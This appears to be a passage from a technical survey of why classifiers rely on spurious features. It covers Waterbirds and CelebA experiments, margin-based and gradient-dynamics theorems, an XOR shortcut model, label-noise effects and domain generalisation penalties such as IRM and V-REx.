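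### Experiments on birds, faces and synthetic data

Sagawa and colleagues tested the same idea on two image datasets that were already benchmarks for spurious correlations. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) had created Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Its task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds regardless of the background pasted behind them. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train models to predict whether a person is blond, with gender as the spurious attribute. Both datasets remain standard, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses them. *SAGE* (2026) gives the number of training images in each group.

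| Waterbirds group | Images | CelebA group | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Non-blond woman | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Non-blond man | 66,874 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Blond woman | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Blond man | 1,387 |

Waterbirds has a minority fraction of 5% and resembles the model in the theorem. CelebA fits the model less well. If being a woman is treated as the spurious sign of being blond, both non-blond women and blond men are exceptions, but only blond men are rare. Non-blond women are the largest group in the dataset. Neither dataset comes near the theorem's limit of 1/2001, so the experiments test the proposed mechanism, not the theorem.

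Sagawa and colleagues used reweighting to train models of increasing size on each dataset. On CelebA they used a ResNet10, a small image network, and varied its width from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they took features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet18 and passed them through up to 10,000 random projections. They then trained an unregularised logistic regression on the result, so the final classifier is linear, as in the theorem.

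They used the same type of model on synthetic data with 3,000 examples, 10% of them in the minority group. Each example has 100 core features with variance 100 and 100 spurious features with variance 1. Averaging each set of 100 gives a core feature with variance 1 and a spurious feature with variance 0.01.

| Data (2020 experiments) | Lowest worst-group error, reached by a small model | Worst-group error of large models with no training error |
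|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% |

The best small models did not fit their training data perfectly. Worst-group training error was 12.4% for the network of width 1 on CelebA and 17.7% for the model with 90 random features on Waterbirds. The large models had no training error on blond men or on waterbirds on land, but did worst on these groups at test time. Average test error fell with model size while worst-group test error rose, so someone who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model. The synthetic result of about 55% is close to the 58% that direct minimisation gives for a 10% minority.

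On synthetic data, Sagawa and colleagues could also change one property at a time. A large model had the lowest worst-group error when they replaced the spurious signal with noise centred on zero, and also when they made the groups equal in size. Making the spurious features more informative relative to the core ones increased the harm from a large model, and small models had the advantage only when the spurious features were at least as informative as the core ones. Relative group size and relative informativeness also determine the comparison of lengths in the proof, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than the image results alone.

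Subsampling, which keeps only as many images from each group as the smallest group contains, removed the harm on all three datasets. It left 5,548 of the 162,770 images in CelebA (3.4%) and 224 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds. A large network trained on the CelebA subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network trained on all the images. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1% and 11.3% respectively.

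Reweighting can also work in a large network if something prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the strength of an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and stopped training when worst-group accuracy on a validation set was highest. Compared with ordinary training under the same tuning, reweighting reduced worst-group error from 36.3% to 12.0% on Waterbirds and from 52.2% to 16.7% on CelebA.

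They found a similar pattern for group DRO, which minimises the highest training loss of any group. On CelebA, group DRO trained to a perfect fit had the same worst-group error as ordinary training, 58.9%, but with early stopping its error was 11.7%. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO had a worst-group error of 23.1%, compared with 40.0% for ordinary training, even though both fitted the training set perfectly. Evidently, a result about the limit of training does not determine how a network behaves after a finite number of steps.

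Large models are not always worse on minority groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained networks of many sizes without reweighting and found that worst-group error stayed the same or fell as size increased. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet18. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size, so the features learned in pretraining probably account for much of the gain. These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that unweighted models had high worst-group error at every size they tried. The damage they report comes from large models losing the benefit of reweighting.

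Later work gives more direct evidence that neural networks memorise minority examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that strongly affects accuracy on minority training examples but has little effect on majority ones. Networks with such neurons fit the minority group in training but do poorly on it at test time.

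Results on Waterbirds also show how much the few minority images contribute. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), group DRO had a worst-group error of 17.8% with the minority groups in the training set and 72.4% without them. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* reports errors below 10% even without minority images. It starts from vision-language models and adds a training stage that makes their features less sensitive to the background, so it uses information that the labelled data lacks.

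### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no value for the threshold N₀, but its proof works only if the dot product of any two training noise vectors is at most σn²/n⁶. A typical dot product is about σn²/√N, so N must be at least of order n¹². For 200,100 examples, that is about 4 × 10⁶³ noise features, more than any real model could have. The same failure occurs in simulations with 3,000 examples and about 10,000 random features, so the real threshold is presumably far lower.

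*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) states a related theorem with a much weaker requirement, that the number of noise features be much larger than log n. In the theorem's limit of infinite data and vanishing regularisation, a linear classifier fits every training example but predicts the spurious attribute, instead of the label, on new ones. This requirement cannot be enough, because a linear classifier with far fewer weights than training examples has almost the same error on the training set as on new data from the same source. It therefore cannot fit every minority example in training and then misclassify all new ones. Up to a logarithmic factor, memorisation needs at least as many noise features as there are minority examples. The threshold therefore lies between m and n¹², a range too wide to be of much practical use.

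The theorem also does not give a rate in n. At a fixed minority fraction, the floor of 2/3 holds for any n, but only if N stays above a threshold that grows with n. In practice, the number of features is usually fixed while the training set grows, so the model eventually cannot fit every example. The theorem does not show when this happens or how the error falls as minority examples accumulate, so it cannot be turned into a required sample size as the two-world floor can.

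The proof depends on the core feature being much noisier than the spurious one. If σc were close to zero, a classifier could give every example a high enough score through the core feature alone, and avoiding the spurious feature would require almost no memorisation. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in real data. They suggest that a rule based on core features might be highly accurate but require larger weights, in which case training could still favour the spurious feature.

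## Reliance on a spurious feature when the core feature is perfect

In the theorem of Sagawa and colleagues, the classifier memorises the minority group because the core feature is too noisy to give every example a high score. That explanation does not fit a task like Waterbirds, where the bird's shape always determines the label. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) ask why classifiers use the background even then. They study only problems that look easy, so that any failure must have a basic cause. They find two such causes, and the first is geometric and affects the maximum-margin classifier itself, while the second comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time.

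### Five constraints and four points

An easy problem, in their sense, meets five constraints:

- A linear classifier that uses only the core features makes no errors in any environment.
- The core features have the same distribution in every environment.
- Among examples with the same label, the core and spurious features are independent.
- The spurious feature is a single number, equal to +B or −B in the training data.
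- The input consists of the core features and the spurious feature side by side, with no mixing between them.

Each constraint rules out a simpler cause of failure. Without the fourth constraint, for example, a problem could have hundreds of weak spurious features whose sum matches every training label, and the maximum-margin classifier would put weight on them.

The simplest problem of this kind is the noise-free two-feature problem, with a core feature equal to the label y and a spurious feature equal to ±B. Only four inputs are possible, and one minority example is enough for the maximum-margin classifier to give the spurious feature zero weight. But maximum-margin classifiers fail on realistic data that meet all five constraints. Nagarajan and colleagues split handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, turned each image into 50,000 random features, and added a spurious feature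 of ±100. Accuracy on test data with the correlation reversed fell steadily as the correlation in training rose from none to perfect.

### The cost of separating more examples

The digits differ from the four points in how hard they are to separate. One measure of this difficulty is V, the length of the shortest weight vector that uses only the core features and gives every training example a score of at least 1 on its correct side. In the four-point problem V is 1 for any number of examples, but it grew with the training set for the digits and for two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

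A small minority group is then cheap to separate by itself. The classifier can use the spurious feature for the majority and save its core weights for the few examples that the spurious feature gets wrong. Let R be V for the minority group divided by V for the whole training set. The full theorem, in the appendix of the paper, bounds the spurious weight ws of the maximum-margin classifier:

1 − 2√(R² + 1/(4B²V²)) ≤ B·ws ≤ 1/R − 1.

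Here V is the value for the whole set. The lower bound applies when the minority's V is less than about half the majority's. Strictly, the bound's R uses a minority vector that also keeps every majority example on the correct side, but this extra requirement made little difference to the lengths that Nagarajan and colleagues measured.

The proof again compares lengths. A spurious weight of 1/B gives majority examples a score of 1 and minority examples a score of −1. Adding twice the minority's shortest core vector raises the minority scores to 1, so a solution exists with squared length 1/B² + 4V²R², and the maximum-margin classifier is at most that long. The spurious feature adds at most B·ws to any score, so the core weights must supply the remaining 1 − B·ws on every example, which takes a length of at least (1 − B·ws)V. Combining this with the limit on the classifier's length gives the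 lower bound on ws. For the upper bound, a positive ws lowers minority scores by B·ws, so the core weights must supply 1 + B·ws on minority examples, which takes a length of at least (1 + B·ws)RV. This cannot exceed V, because the core-only solution is always available and has length V.

The informal version in the main text has √R where this argument gives R. The formal statement and the last line of the proof also omit the square on R, but the inequality just before that line includes it. With R = 0.1 and a large B, the proof gives a lower bound of 0.8 on B·ws, while the informal version gives only 0.37.

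Suppose V grows like n^κ. A minority group of πn examples then has R = (πn)^κ/n^κ = π^κ, which does not depend on the sample size n. The table uses κ = ½ and ignores the term with B, which shrinks as V grows.

| Minority fraction π | Ratio R | Lower bound on B·ws | Upper bound on B·ws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.94 | 31 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 9.0 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 |
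| 50% | 0.71 | none | 0.41 |

More data in the same proportions therefore does not help while V keeps growing this way. The result is much weaker when V grows more slowly. At κ = ¼ the lower bound for a 5% minority is only 0.05, and at κ = 0.1 the bound is positive only when the minority is below about 0.1%. The upper bound is loose too. When the groups are equal, the spurious feature carries no information, but the bound still allows it a weight of 0.41.

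Nagarajan and colleagues observed the growth of V but did not prove it. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. If the core features separate the two classes by a fixed gap, V cannot grow beyond the length that this gap requires. Suppose that π = 1% and that V grows like √n up to 10,000 examples and then stays constant. The lower bound falls to zero at 250,000 examples. At a million, the minority group has 10,000 examples, so R reaches 1 and the upper bound forces the spurious weight to zero. More data then does solve the problem, and the number of examples required again scales as 1/π.

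The theorem also bounds a weight, not an error rate. If a majority example exactly on the margin had its background swapped, its score would be 1 − 2B·ws, so the classifier would get it wrong whenever B·ws exceeds ½. The number of new examples that close to the margin depends on the data.

A small tabular experiment from the same paper shows that the errors can be substantial even when the classifier doesn't have more weights than training examples. The classifier predicted obesity from 20 features of a person's body and habits. When trained on the original data, a maximum-margin classifier made no test errors and gave almost no weight to whether the person used public transport. Nagarajan and colleagues then selected 591 training examples so that this feature agreed with the label in all but 10 of them. The new classifier was 99.5% accurate on test examples where the feature agreed with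 the label and 57.2% accurate where it did not. V also grew with the size of the training set in this experiment.

The spurious feature may be hard to spot. In another experiment, photographs of cats and dogs were tinted blue or green independently of the label, with only about 18 green images among 18,000. A neural network lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when every test image was green. The tint alone did not predict the label, but the difference between the two colour channels is a copy of the picture whose sign depends on the tint, so a pattern in it that indicates "dog" in a blue image indicates "cat" in a green one. The loss was smaller when 10% of the training images were green.

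### A model in which the growth can be calculated

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a failure without assuming anything about V. Each input has d numbers: a core feature equal to y, a spurious feature equal to ±B, and d − 2 noise features with variance 1. The classifier that uses only the core feature has a weight vector of length 1 and makes no errors.

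V is easy to approximate in this model by treating the noise vectors of different examples as orthogonal. To separate N examples without the spurious feature, the classifier can put weight c on the core feature and make up the remaining 1 − c through each example's own noise, at a total squared length of c² + N(1 − c)²/d. The minimum squared length is N/(N + d), so V grows like √N while N is much smaller than d, then levels off at 1. While V is growing and B is large, minimising the full squared length gives B·ws ≈ 1 − 2π. For a 5% minority that is 0.90, which is within the table's range of 0.55 to 3.5.

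Puli and colleagues' theorem covers k minority examples out of n, where k is below n/10. If d is at least C₁k·ln(3n) and B exceeds C₂√(d/k), for constants C₁ and C₂ that do not depend on the data, then B·ws is greater than the core weight with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n). The average score of a new minority example is then negative, and the classifier misclassifies at least half of that group, a lower bound on error that the more general theorem does not give.

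The conditions allow d to be smaller than n, so the guarantee does not require overparameterisation. However, if d = τn, the minority fraction must be below τ/(C₁ ln(3n)). This limit falls as n grows, so for a fixed τ and minority fraction, the guarantee no longer holds once n is large enough.

Puli and colleagues propose losses that penalise scores above a target as well as below it, to push all training examples towards the same score. If d is less than n and every training example has exactly the same score b on its correct side, the weights solve n linear equations in d unknowns. Putting weight b on the core feature and zero on the others is a solution, and with probability 1 it is the only one. The argument requires a perfect core feature. It also requires more examples than features, since otherwise many weight vectors give equal scores.

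### Gradient descent stopped after a finite time

The second mechanism appears even in the four-point problem, where the maximum-margin classifier does not rely on the spurious feature. Gradient descent converges to that classifier so slowly that the spurious feature still has some weight after any realistic training time.

Let p = 1 − π be the majority share. All weights start at zero, so every example has the same loss and the first update moves the weights along the average of y·x. That average is 1 for the core feature and (2p − 1)B for the spurious one. With p = 0.9 and B = 1, the spurious weight initially grows 80% as fast as the core weight. The gradients shrink as the scores rise, so correcting this early bias takes a very long time.

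For the exponential loss exp(−y w·x), with B = 1 and infinitely small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the problem exactly. After training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate), the scores of the two groups are

majority: ln(1 + 2pt)

minority: ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The core weight is half the sum of these scores, and the spurious weight is half their difference. The difference increases towards ln(p/(1 − p)), so the spurious weight never falls. At p = 0.9, it rises towards 1.10. Its share declines only because the core weight keeps growing.

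| Training time t | Spurious weight relative to core weight, p = 0.9 | The same, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 89% |
| 100 | 26% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 30% |
| 100,000,000 | 6% | 14% |

In each of the last two rows, the training time is the square of the one in the row above, and the share is roughly half. Reducing the share to 1% at p = 0.9 would take a training time of about 10⁴⁸.

Their second theorem extends this to any easy problem in which the core features have the same empirical distribution in the majority and minority groups, which ensures that the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. Up to constants, the spurious contribution to a score, divided by the core contribution, lies between

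ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))]/ln t and ln[p/(1 − p)]/ln t.

At p = 0.9, the numerators are 0.38 and 2.20. At p = 0.5 both are zero, so the spurious feature has no lasting effect without a correlation. Both bounds depend on t only through ln t, so halving either one requires squaring the training time. The full version replaces the two 1s in the lower bound with a constant that depends on B and on the largest margin in the training set, and also divides the bound by that margin. The upper bound holds because the spurious weight stops growing at ln(p/(1 − p))/(2B), while the core scores grow in proportion to ln t.

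*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) proves that the weights roughly align with the maximum-margin direction much earlier than the asymptotic rate suggests. The exact solution behaves this way too. At t = 10 and p = 0.9, the weights are already within 25 degrees of that direction, but the remaining angle closes slowly.

A classifier can keep a share of its weight on the spurious feature without making errors. In the four-point problem with B = 1, the minority score is positive from the start of training, so the classifier is right about both groups throughout. However, a stronger spurious feature at test time could outweigh the core feature. With a share of 26%, the spurious feature would have to be 3.8 times as large as in training.

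A simulation by Puli and colleagues shows the more damaging case, in which the spurious feature is already large in training. They used n = 1,000, d = 300, B = 10 and a 10% minority. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was about 10⁻⁹, but accuracy was about 30% on new minority examples and 90% on majority ones. They attribute this gap to the maximum-margin classifier. Their theorem may not cover the simulation, though. Since k·ln(3n) is about 800 and d is 300, the theorem applies only if C₁ is below 0.38.

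The early steps of training offer another explanation. In the first step, the spurious feature changes the majority scores 80 times as much as the core feature. Once the majority group has a low loss, most of the remaining gradient comes from about 100 minority examples. An update that weights these examples equally raises each one's score by about 100 through the core feature they share, but by about 300 through its own noise. The classifier therefore memorises them faster than it learns the core feature, which removes the loss that would have driven further learning.

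### Isolating the effect of training time

Real data usually have both problems. To separate them, Nagarajan and colleagues used the fact that duplicating an example leaves the maximum-margin classifier unchanged. They made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. In this control set of 60,000 images, the spurious feature is uncorrelated with the label, and both groups contain the same digits. They then duplicated the images in which the feature agrees with the label until that group was ten times as large as the other, which gave a second set of 330,000 images. If a classifier relies more on the spurious feature after training on this set than on the control set, the difference must come from the dynamics of training.

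In these 2020 experiments, networks trained on the duplicated set lost more accuracy than those trained on the control set when the spurious feature changed its sign or scale at test time. The same happened with CIFAR-10 images marked by coloured lines. In that experiment, 5,000 distinct images were expanded to 50,000 in the control set and 455,000 in the duplicated set. The CIFAR-10 network trained on the control set was not completely robust either, so neural networks probably also fail for reasons that the linear theory leaves out.

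The two mechanisms need different remedies. Reweighting or oversampling the minority group by a factor of p/(1 − p) makes the effective majority share one half, which removes the bias caused by finite training but cannot change the maximum-margin limit. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest changing that limit by scaling down the minority group's scores when computing the margin, which forces the classifier to separate that group more widely. Both remedies require knowing which examples belong to the minority. An L2 penalty on the weights works without that information and greatly speeds up convergence to the maximum-margin direction, but it does not fix the geometric problem.

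### A shortcut that a network learns first

In all the problems so far, a linear classifier could use the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a core feature that is perfect but not linear. Each input has d coordinates equal to +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they are equal. Neither coordinate predicts the label by itself, so a linear classifier cannot use them. The third coordinate is spurious and equals the label except in a fraction π of examples. The remaining coordinates are noise.

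The learner is a neural network with one hidden layer. LaBonte and Muthukumar train both of its layers by stochastic gradient descent, which here computes each update from a fresh batch of examples. Their theorem applies when π is much smaller than 1/log d. After a number of steps of order log(d)/η, where η is the learning rate, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, for a large constant C. (If the initial weights are not very small, the number of steps is lower by a factor of log log d.)

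A similar network learns XOR from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, when there is no spurious coordinate, but that many examples are not enough when there is one. Because every training step uses new data, this result applies to sample size as well as training time.

The network comes to rely on the spurious feature because that feature's weights become large first. At each step, the spurious feature's weight in a given neuron increases by roughly η times the sum of its current size and the initial weight scale, so it grows exponentially. The weights on the core feature can grow by a similar proportion per step, but the constant term in their update is smaller by a factor of about √d. After roughly log log(d)/η steps, the network's predictions depend almost entirely on the spurious coordinate. The majority examples then have high scores and small gradients. This slows the growth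 of the spurious weights, but it also multiplies the growth of the core weights by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the scores rise.

π has to be so small for the spurious weight to keep growing during this last phase. If π is constant, growth stops when the average score reaches ln((1 − π)/π), which is 2.2 at π = 0.1. The same expression limits the spurious weight in the linear problem. In simulations with d = 100, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the network can learn XOR after all if π is large enough. The network still retained the spurious feature, with some neurons specialising in it and others in XOR.

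The paper gives no full proof for this case, but it analyses a simplified single neuron in which the core weight grows at a rate of 2π(1 − π)ln((1 − π)/π). If the core weight starts at 0.001, it overtakes the spurious weight after about 18/η steps at π = 0.1, 84/η at π = 0.01 and 571/η at π = 0.001. The number of steps, and so the number of examples, therefore grows almost as fast as 1/π.

### Finding minority examples from early mistakes

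Because the spurious feature dominates early in training, a network trained only briefly tends to misclassify minority examples, and its mistakes can be used to find them. *Just Train Twice*, a method from 2021, trains a network briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong and trains a second network with extra copies of them. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the brief training should last at least as long as their first phase, since a network stopped earlier may make mistakes that have little to do with the minority group.

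Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that the groups become separable early in training. They consider a wide network with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss on more examples than input features. At first the network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to training time. With two classes of equal size, the core contribution is proportional to the squared strength of the core feature, and the spurious contribution is proportional to (1 − 2π) times the squared strength of the spurious feature.

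If π = 0.05 and the two features are equally strong, these contributions are in the ratio 1 to 0.9. Without noise, majority outputs then grow at a relative rate of 1.9 and minority outputs at 0.1. The network classifies both groups correctly on average, so looking for misclassified examples would miss most of the minority, but the outputs still form two clusters. If the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, the rates are 4.6 and −2.6, and the network also misclassifies the minority examples.

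Yang and colleagues' method, SPARE, therefore clusters the outputs within each class after the first few passes through the data, then samples examples in inverse proportion to the size of their cluster. It needs no group labels. In their experiments it raised worst-group accuracy by up to 21.1 percentage points over earlier methods and was up to 12 times faster.

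## Noisy labels and many irrelevant features

An example that a network gets wrong early in training may belong to the minority group, or it may be mislabeled. The theorems so far assume correct labels. An interpolating classifier must also fit the wrong labels, and because a core feature points to the right label, the classifier has to use other features to do so. These can reduce its accuracy after a distribution shift.

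Models with higher accuracy on the training distribution usually also have higher accuracy after a shift, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that fitting wrong labels can reverse this relationship.

### A bound for shifts that oppose the learned weights

The inputs have a few core features and many irrelevant ones, called nuisance features. Some linear classifier that uses only the core features makes no errors on the true labels. The shift adds a random number δᵢ to each irrelevant feature and leaves the core features unchanged. These numbers are independent, and each has mean νᵢ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

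Suppose the learned classifier w has nonzero weights on K irrelevant features. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each of these K weights has an absolute value between τ and M.
- The shift opposes the weights on average, so that the sum of wᵢνᵢ is at most −γ times the sum of |wᵢ|, for some γ > 0.
- No input has a score above γτK before the shift.

Let s be the highest score before the shift. Then the shift turns any positive prediction negative with probability at least

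1 − exp(−(γτK − s)²/(2σ²M²K)).

The proof uses the change in the score, the sum of wᵢδᵢ, which has mean at most −γτK and spread at most σM√K. A prediction stays positive only if this sum exceeds its mean by at least γτK − s, and a standard tail bound limits the probability of that.

For example, let all K weights equal 0.1 and s = 1. Suppose the shift moves each feature against its weight by 0.25 on average, with variance 0.001, as in Sanyal and colleagues' simulations. Each feature then lowers the score by 0.025 on average, so 40 features reduce it to zero. The bound is 53% at K = 41, 95% at K = 42 and over 99.99% at K = 45. Because the shift varies so little, a positive prediction changes almost exactly when its score is smaller than the average total drop.

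The same shift makes negative scores more negative. With balanced classes, it can therefore cause nearly all of one class to be misclassified without adding errors on the other, for a total error of about one half.

A corollary drops the limit on all scores and uses only the share of inputs with low scores. It also allows some shifts to raise scores and others to lower them, but it applies the share from one predicted class to both kinds of shift. If w labels every input positive and half of the shifts raise the scores, at most about half of the predictions change, yet the published bound can approach 1. Using each class's own share corrects the bound.

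### Lower error before the shift, higher error after it

Weights on irrelevant features also cause errors without a shift, because they add noise to the score. That noise depends on the Euclidean length of the vector of these weights. If a shift moves every irrelevant feature against the sign of its weight, the damage depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Spreading the weight over more features can lower the length and raise the sum.

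Suppose the core feature is ±1 with weight 1, the irrelevant features have variance 0.1, and the shift is exactly 0.25 against each weight.

| Irrelevant weights | Length | Sum of absolute values | Error before shift | Error after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of size 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.7% | 25% |
| 16 of size 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 2.4% | 44% |

The classifier with 16 weights does better on the training distribution and much worse after the shift, but it does much worse only because the shift matches the sign of every weight. If the signs of the shift and the weights are unrelated, the score typically changes by 0.25 times the length of the weight vector, which is 0.5 for the classifier with 4 weights and 0.4 for the one with 16, so the additional features do no extra harm.

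Sanyal and colleagues argue that a slight misalignment between the shift and the weights is enough for their result. But if the signs of the shift and the weights are unrelated, the total displacement grows like √K rather than K. Their simulations avoid this problem by computing the shift from the trained classifier, so each classifier is tested on a shift designed against it. Such a shift is more like an adversarial attack than the change in data at a new hospital. A fixed shift could have a similar effect if the features were spurious, because their weights would then have predictable signs.

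### What grows with the number of examples

The sample size n and the share q of flipped labels affect the theorem only indirectly, through the number and size of the irrelevant weights. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a larger dataset with the same q contains more wrong labels, and that fitting them takes more irrelevant weight.

They support this with a proposition about the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest w that gives every example exactly its target score. The proposition bounds only the largest irrelevant weight from below, but the theorem requires a lower bound on the smallest nonzero one. The proof of the proposition also moves an elementwise product outside a matrix product, which is not valid in general.

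A direct calculation does show growth, within limits. Let the core feature equal the true label, and let there be N irrelevant features with standard normal values. For n below N, write r = n/(N − n). The squared length of the irrelevant weights in the minimum-norm interpolator is then approximately

r[4q(1 − q) + (1 − 2q)²/(1 + r)²].

With correct labels, only the second term remains, and it shrinks once n passes N/2 because the classifier then relies mainly on the core feature. Wrong labels add a term that grows without limit as n approaches N. The table uses N = 1,000.

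| Examples | Irrelevant length, correct labels | Irrelevant length, 20% flipped | Core weight, 20% flipped | Error before shift, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 43% |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 36% |
| 900 | 0.30 | 2.41 | 0.54 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 1.2% |

The last row has more examples than weights, so the classifier is the least-squares fit and no longer matches every label. In this case, more data does solve the problem. The irrelevant weights keep growing only if the classifier keeps fitting every wrong label, which requires the number of features to grow with the dataset.

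Sanyal and colleagues ran simulations with 300 features and at most a few hundred examples. A linear classifier with 300 weights can usually separate even random labels on up to about 600 examples, so these simulations never had enough examples to make fitting wrong labels impossible.

### Simulations and image datasets

In the main simulation, Sanyal and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels and trained logistic regression with an L1 penalty on one core feature and 299 irrelevant ones. They tested on correct labels. The core feature has a shifted mean for a tenth of the examples, so it does not separate the classes perfectly, although the theorem assumes it does.

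Sanyal and colleagues found that when some training labels were wrong, accuracy before the shift rose from about 60% to about 70% as the training set grew, while accuracy after the shift fell slightly, staying near 50%. With correct labels, both accuracies were roughly 90% or higher and rose together. The number and average size of the weights on irrelevant features grew with the dataset, and they grew faster when more labels were wrong. When they turned the shift away from the learned weights, the negative relationship between the two accuracies weakened, and it became positive as the angle between the shift and the weights approached 90 degrees.

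They also trained networks of different widths to classify coloured digits as 0–4 or 5–9. They tied colour to the label in 35% of one training environment, 70% of another and 10% of the test set. Networks that were more accurate on the training distribution were also more accurate after the shift when 0% or 15% of labels were flipped, but less accurate when 20% or 25% were flipped. Accuracy after the shift was about 85–88% with no flipped labels and 40–44% with 25% flipped.

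In their largest experiment, they fine-tuned about 400 pretrained networks on satellite images with five labels. The label matched the region of the world in 90% of the training images, and they replaced labels at random with probability one half. Among networks that fitted every training label, higher accuracy before the shift went with lower accuracy after it. The relationship was positive among networks that did not fit every label because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size. When they removed the link between region and label, the correlation was close to zero. This fits the sign argument, since without that link the memorising weights have no consistent direction for the shift to oppose.

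The image experiments varied the model but not the amount of data, so the claim that larger datasets can make things worse rests on the simulations.

### Label noise and the choice between features

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, reach the opposite conclusion about dataset size. They ask whether wrong labels make an interpolating classifier rely on a spurious feature. In their model, the core features separate the true labels perfectly, the spurious feature differs from the true label in a fraction π of examples, and each label flips with probability q.

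A classifier that uses only core features must memorise every flipped example, or nq in total. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature must memorise the examples in which that feature disagrees with the recorded label, which number

n(π + (1 − 2π)q).

The spurious-only classifier doesn't have to memorise minority examples with flipped labels, because there the spurious feature agrees with the wrong label. It memorises nπ(1 − 2q) more examples than the core-only classifier, where n is the number of examples, π the minority fraction and q the fraction of labels flipped. With 1,000 examples and π = 1%, the core-only classifier memorises 0 examples and the spurious-only one 10 if all labels are correct. With 25% of labels flipped, they memorise 250 and 255, so the advantage of the core features falls from 10 examples to 5.

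The rest of the argument compares lengths, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues did without label noise. Let C be the average squared length that memorising one example adds. The core-only classifier is at least as long as the spurious-only one if

squared core weights − squared spurious weights ≥ nπ(1 − 2q)C.

The left side is the extra length needed when the core features are harder to use. If this extra length stays fixed, the core-only classifier becomes shorter once there is enough data, and the required n is proportional to 1/(π(1 − 2q)). Flipping 25% of labels doubles the required n, and flipping 40% multiplies it by five.

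This is consistent with the growth in irrelevant weights, which depends on the total number of wrong labels rather than the difference between the counts. But it holds only if the left side of the inequality stops growing. In Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the core length grew with the training set. If it grows like √n, both sides grow in proportion to n, and more data may not change the outcome.

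The theorem compares two extreme classifiers and does not bound an error rate. Qiao and Low acknowledge that a classifier using both core and spurious features can have a shorter weight vector than either. The weights of such a classifier can be calculated when both features take only two values, the noise vectors are orthogonal and each group has the same share q of flipped labels. Minimising the squared length then shows that the flips multiply both weights by 1 − 2q, which leaves their ratio unchanged. In that case, label noise does harm through the noise the classifier memorises, rather than by strengthening its preference for the spurious feature.

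Qiao and Low did find such a preference in simulations with 3,000 irrelevant features, core features that vary within each class, and 1,000 examples, only about 10 of which belonged to the minority group. Minority error was close to zero with correct labels. It rose much faster than majority error as they flipped more labels, and fell when they added data.

### When domain generalisation algorithms help

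Domain generalisation means using data from several environments to learn a classifier that works in a new one. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty when rescaling the classifier's output would lower the loss in one of the environments. V-REx penalises the variance of the loss across environments. Qiao and Low argue that both penalties also discourage memorisation.

The analysis of IRM uses an environment with a single example, where the penalty multiplies the ordinary gradient by a factor that depends on the example's score in favour of its recorded label. With a penalty strength of 100, the factor is negative for scores between about 0.01 and 1.26, so training lowers these scores instead of raising them. This makes it hard to memorise examples one at a time. In a real environment the penalty depends on an average over many examples, so the calculation explains why IRM tends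 to hinder memorisation but does not guarantee that it will. At the same penalty strength, V-REx reverses the gradient in any environment whose loss is more than 0.005 below the average.

Their 2024 experiments on coloured digits fit this explanation. Colour agreed with the label for 90% of the examples in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The table gives test accuracy after 5,000 training steps.

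| Flipped labels | Ordinary training | Group DRO | V-REx | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 84.5% | 84.1% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 57.8% | 73.2% |

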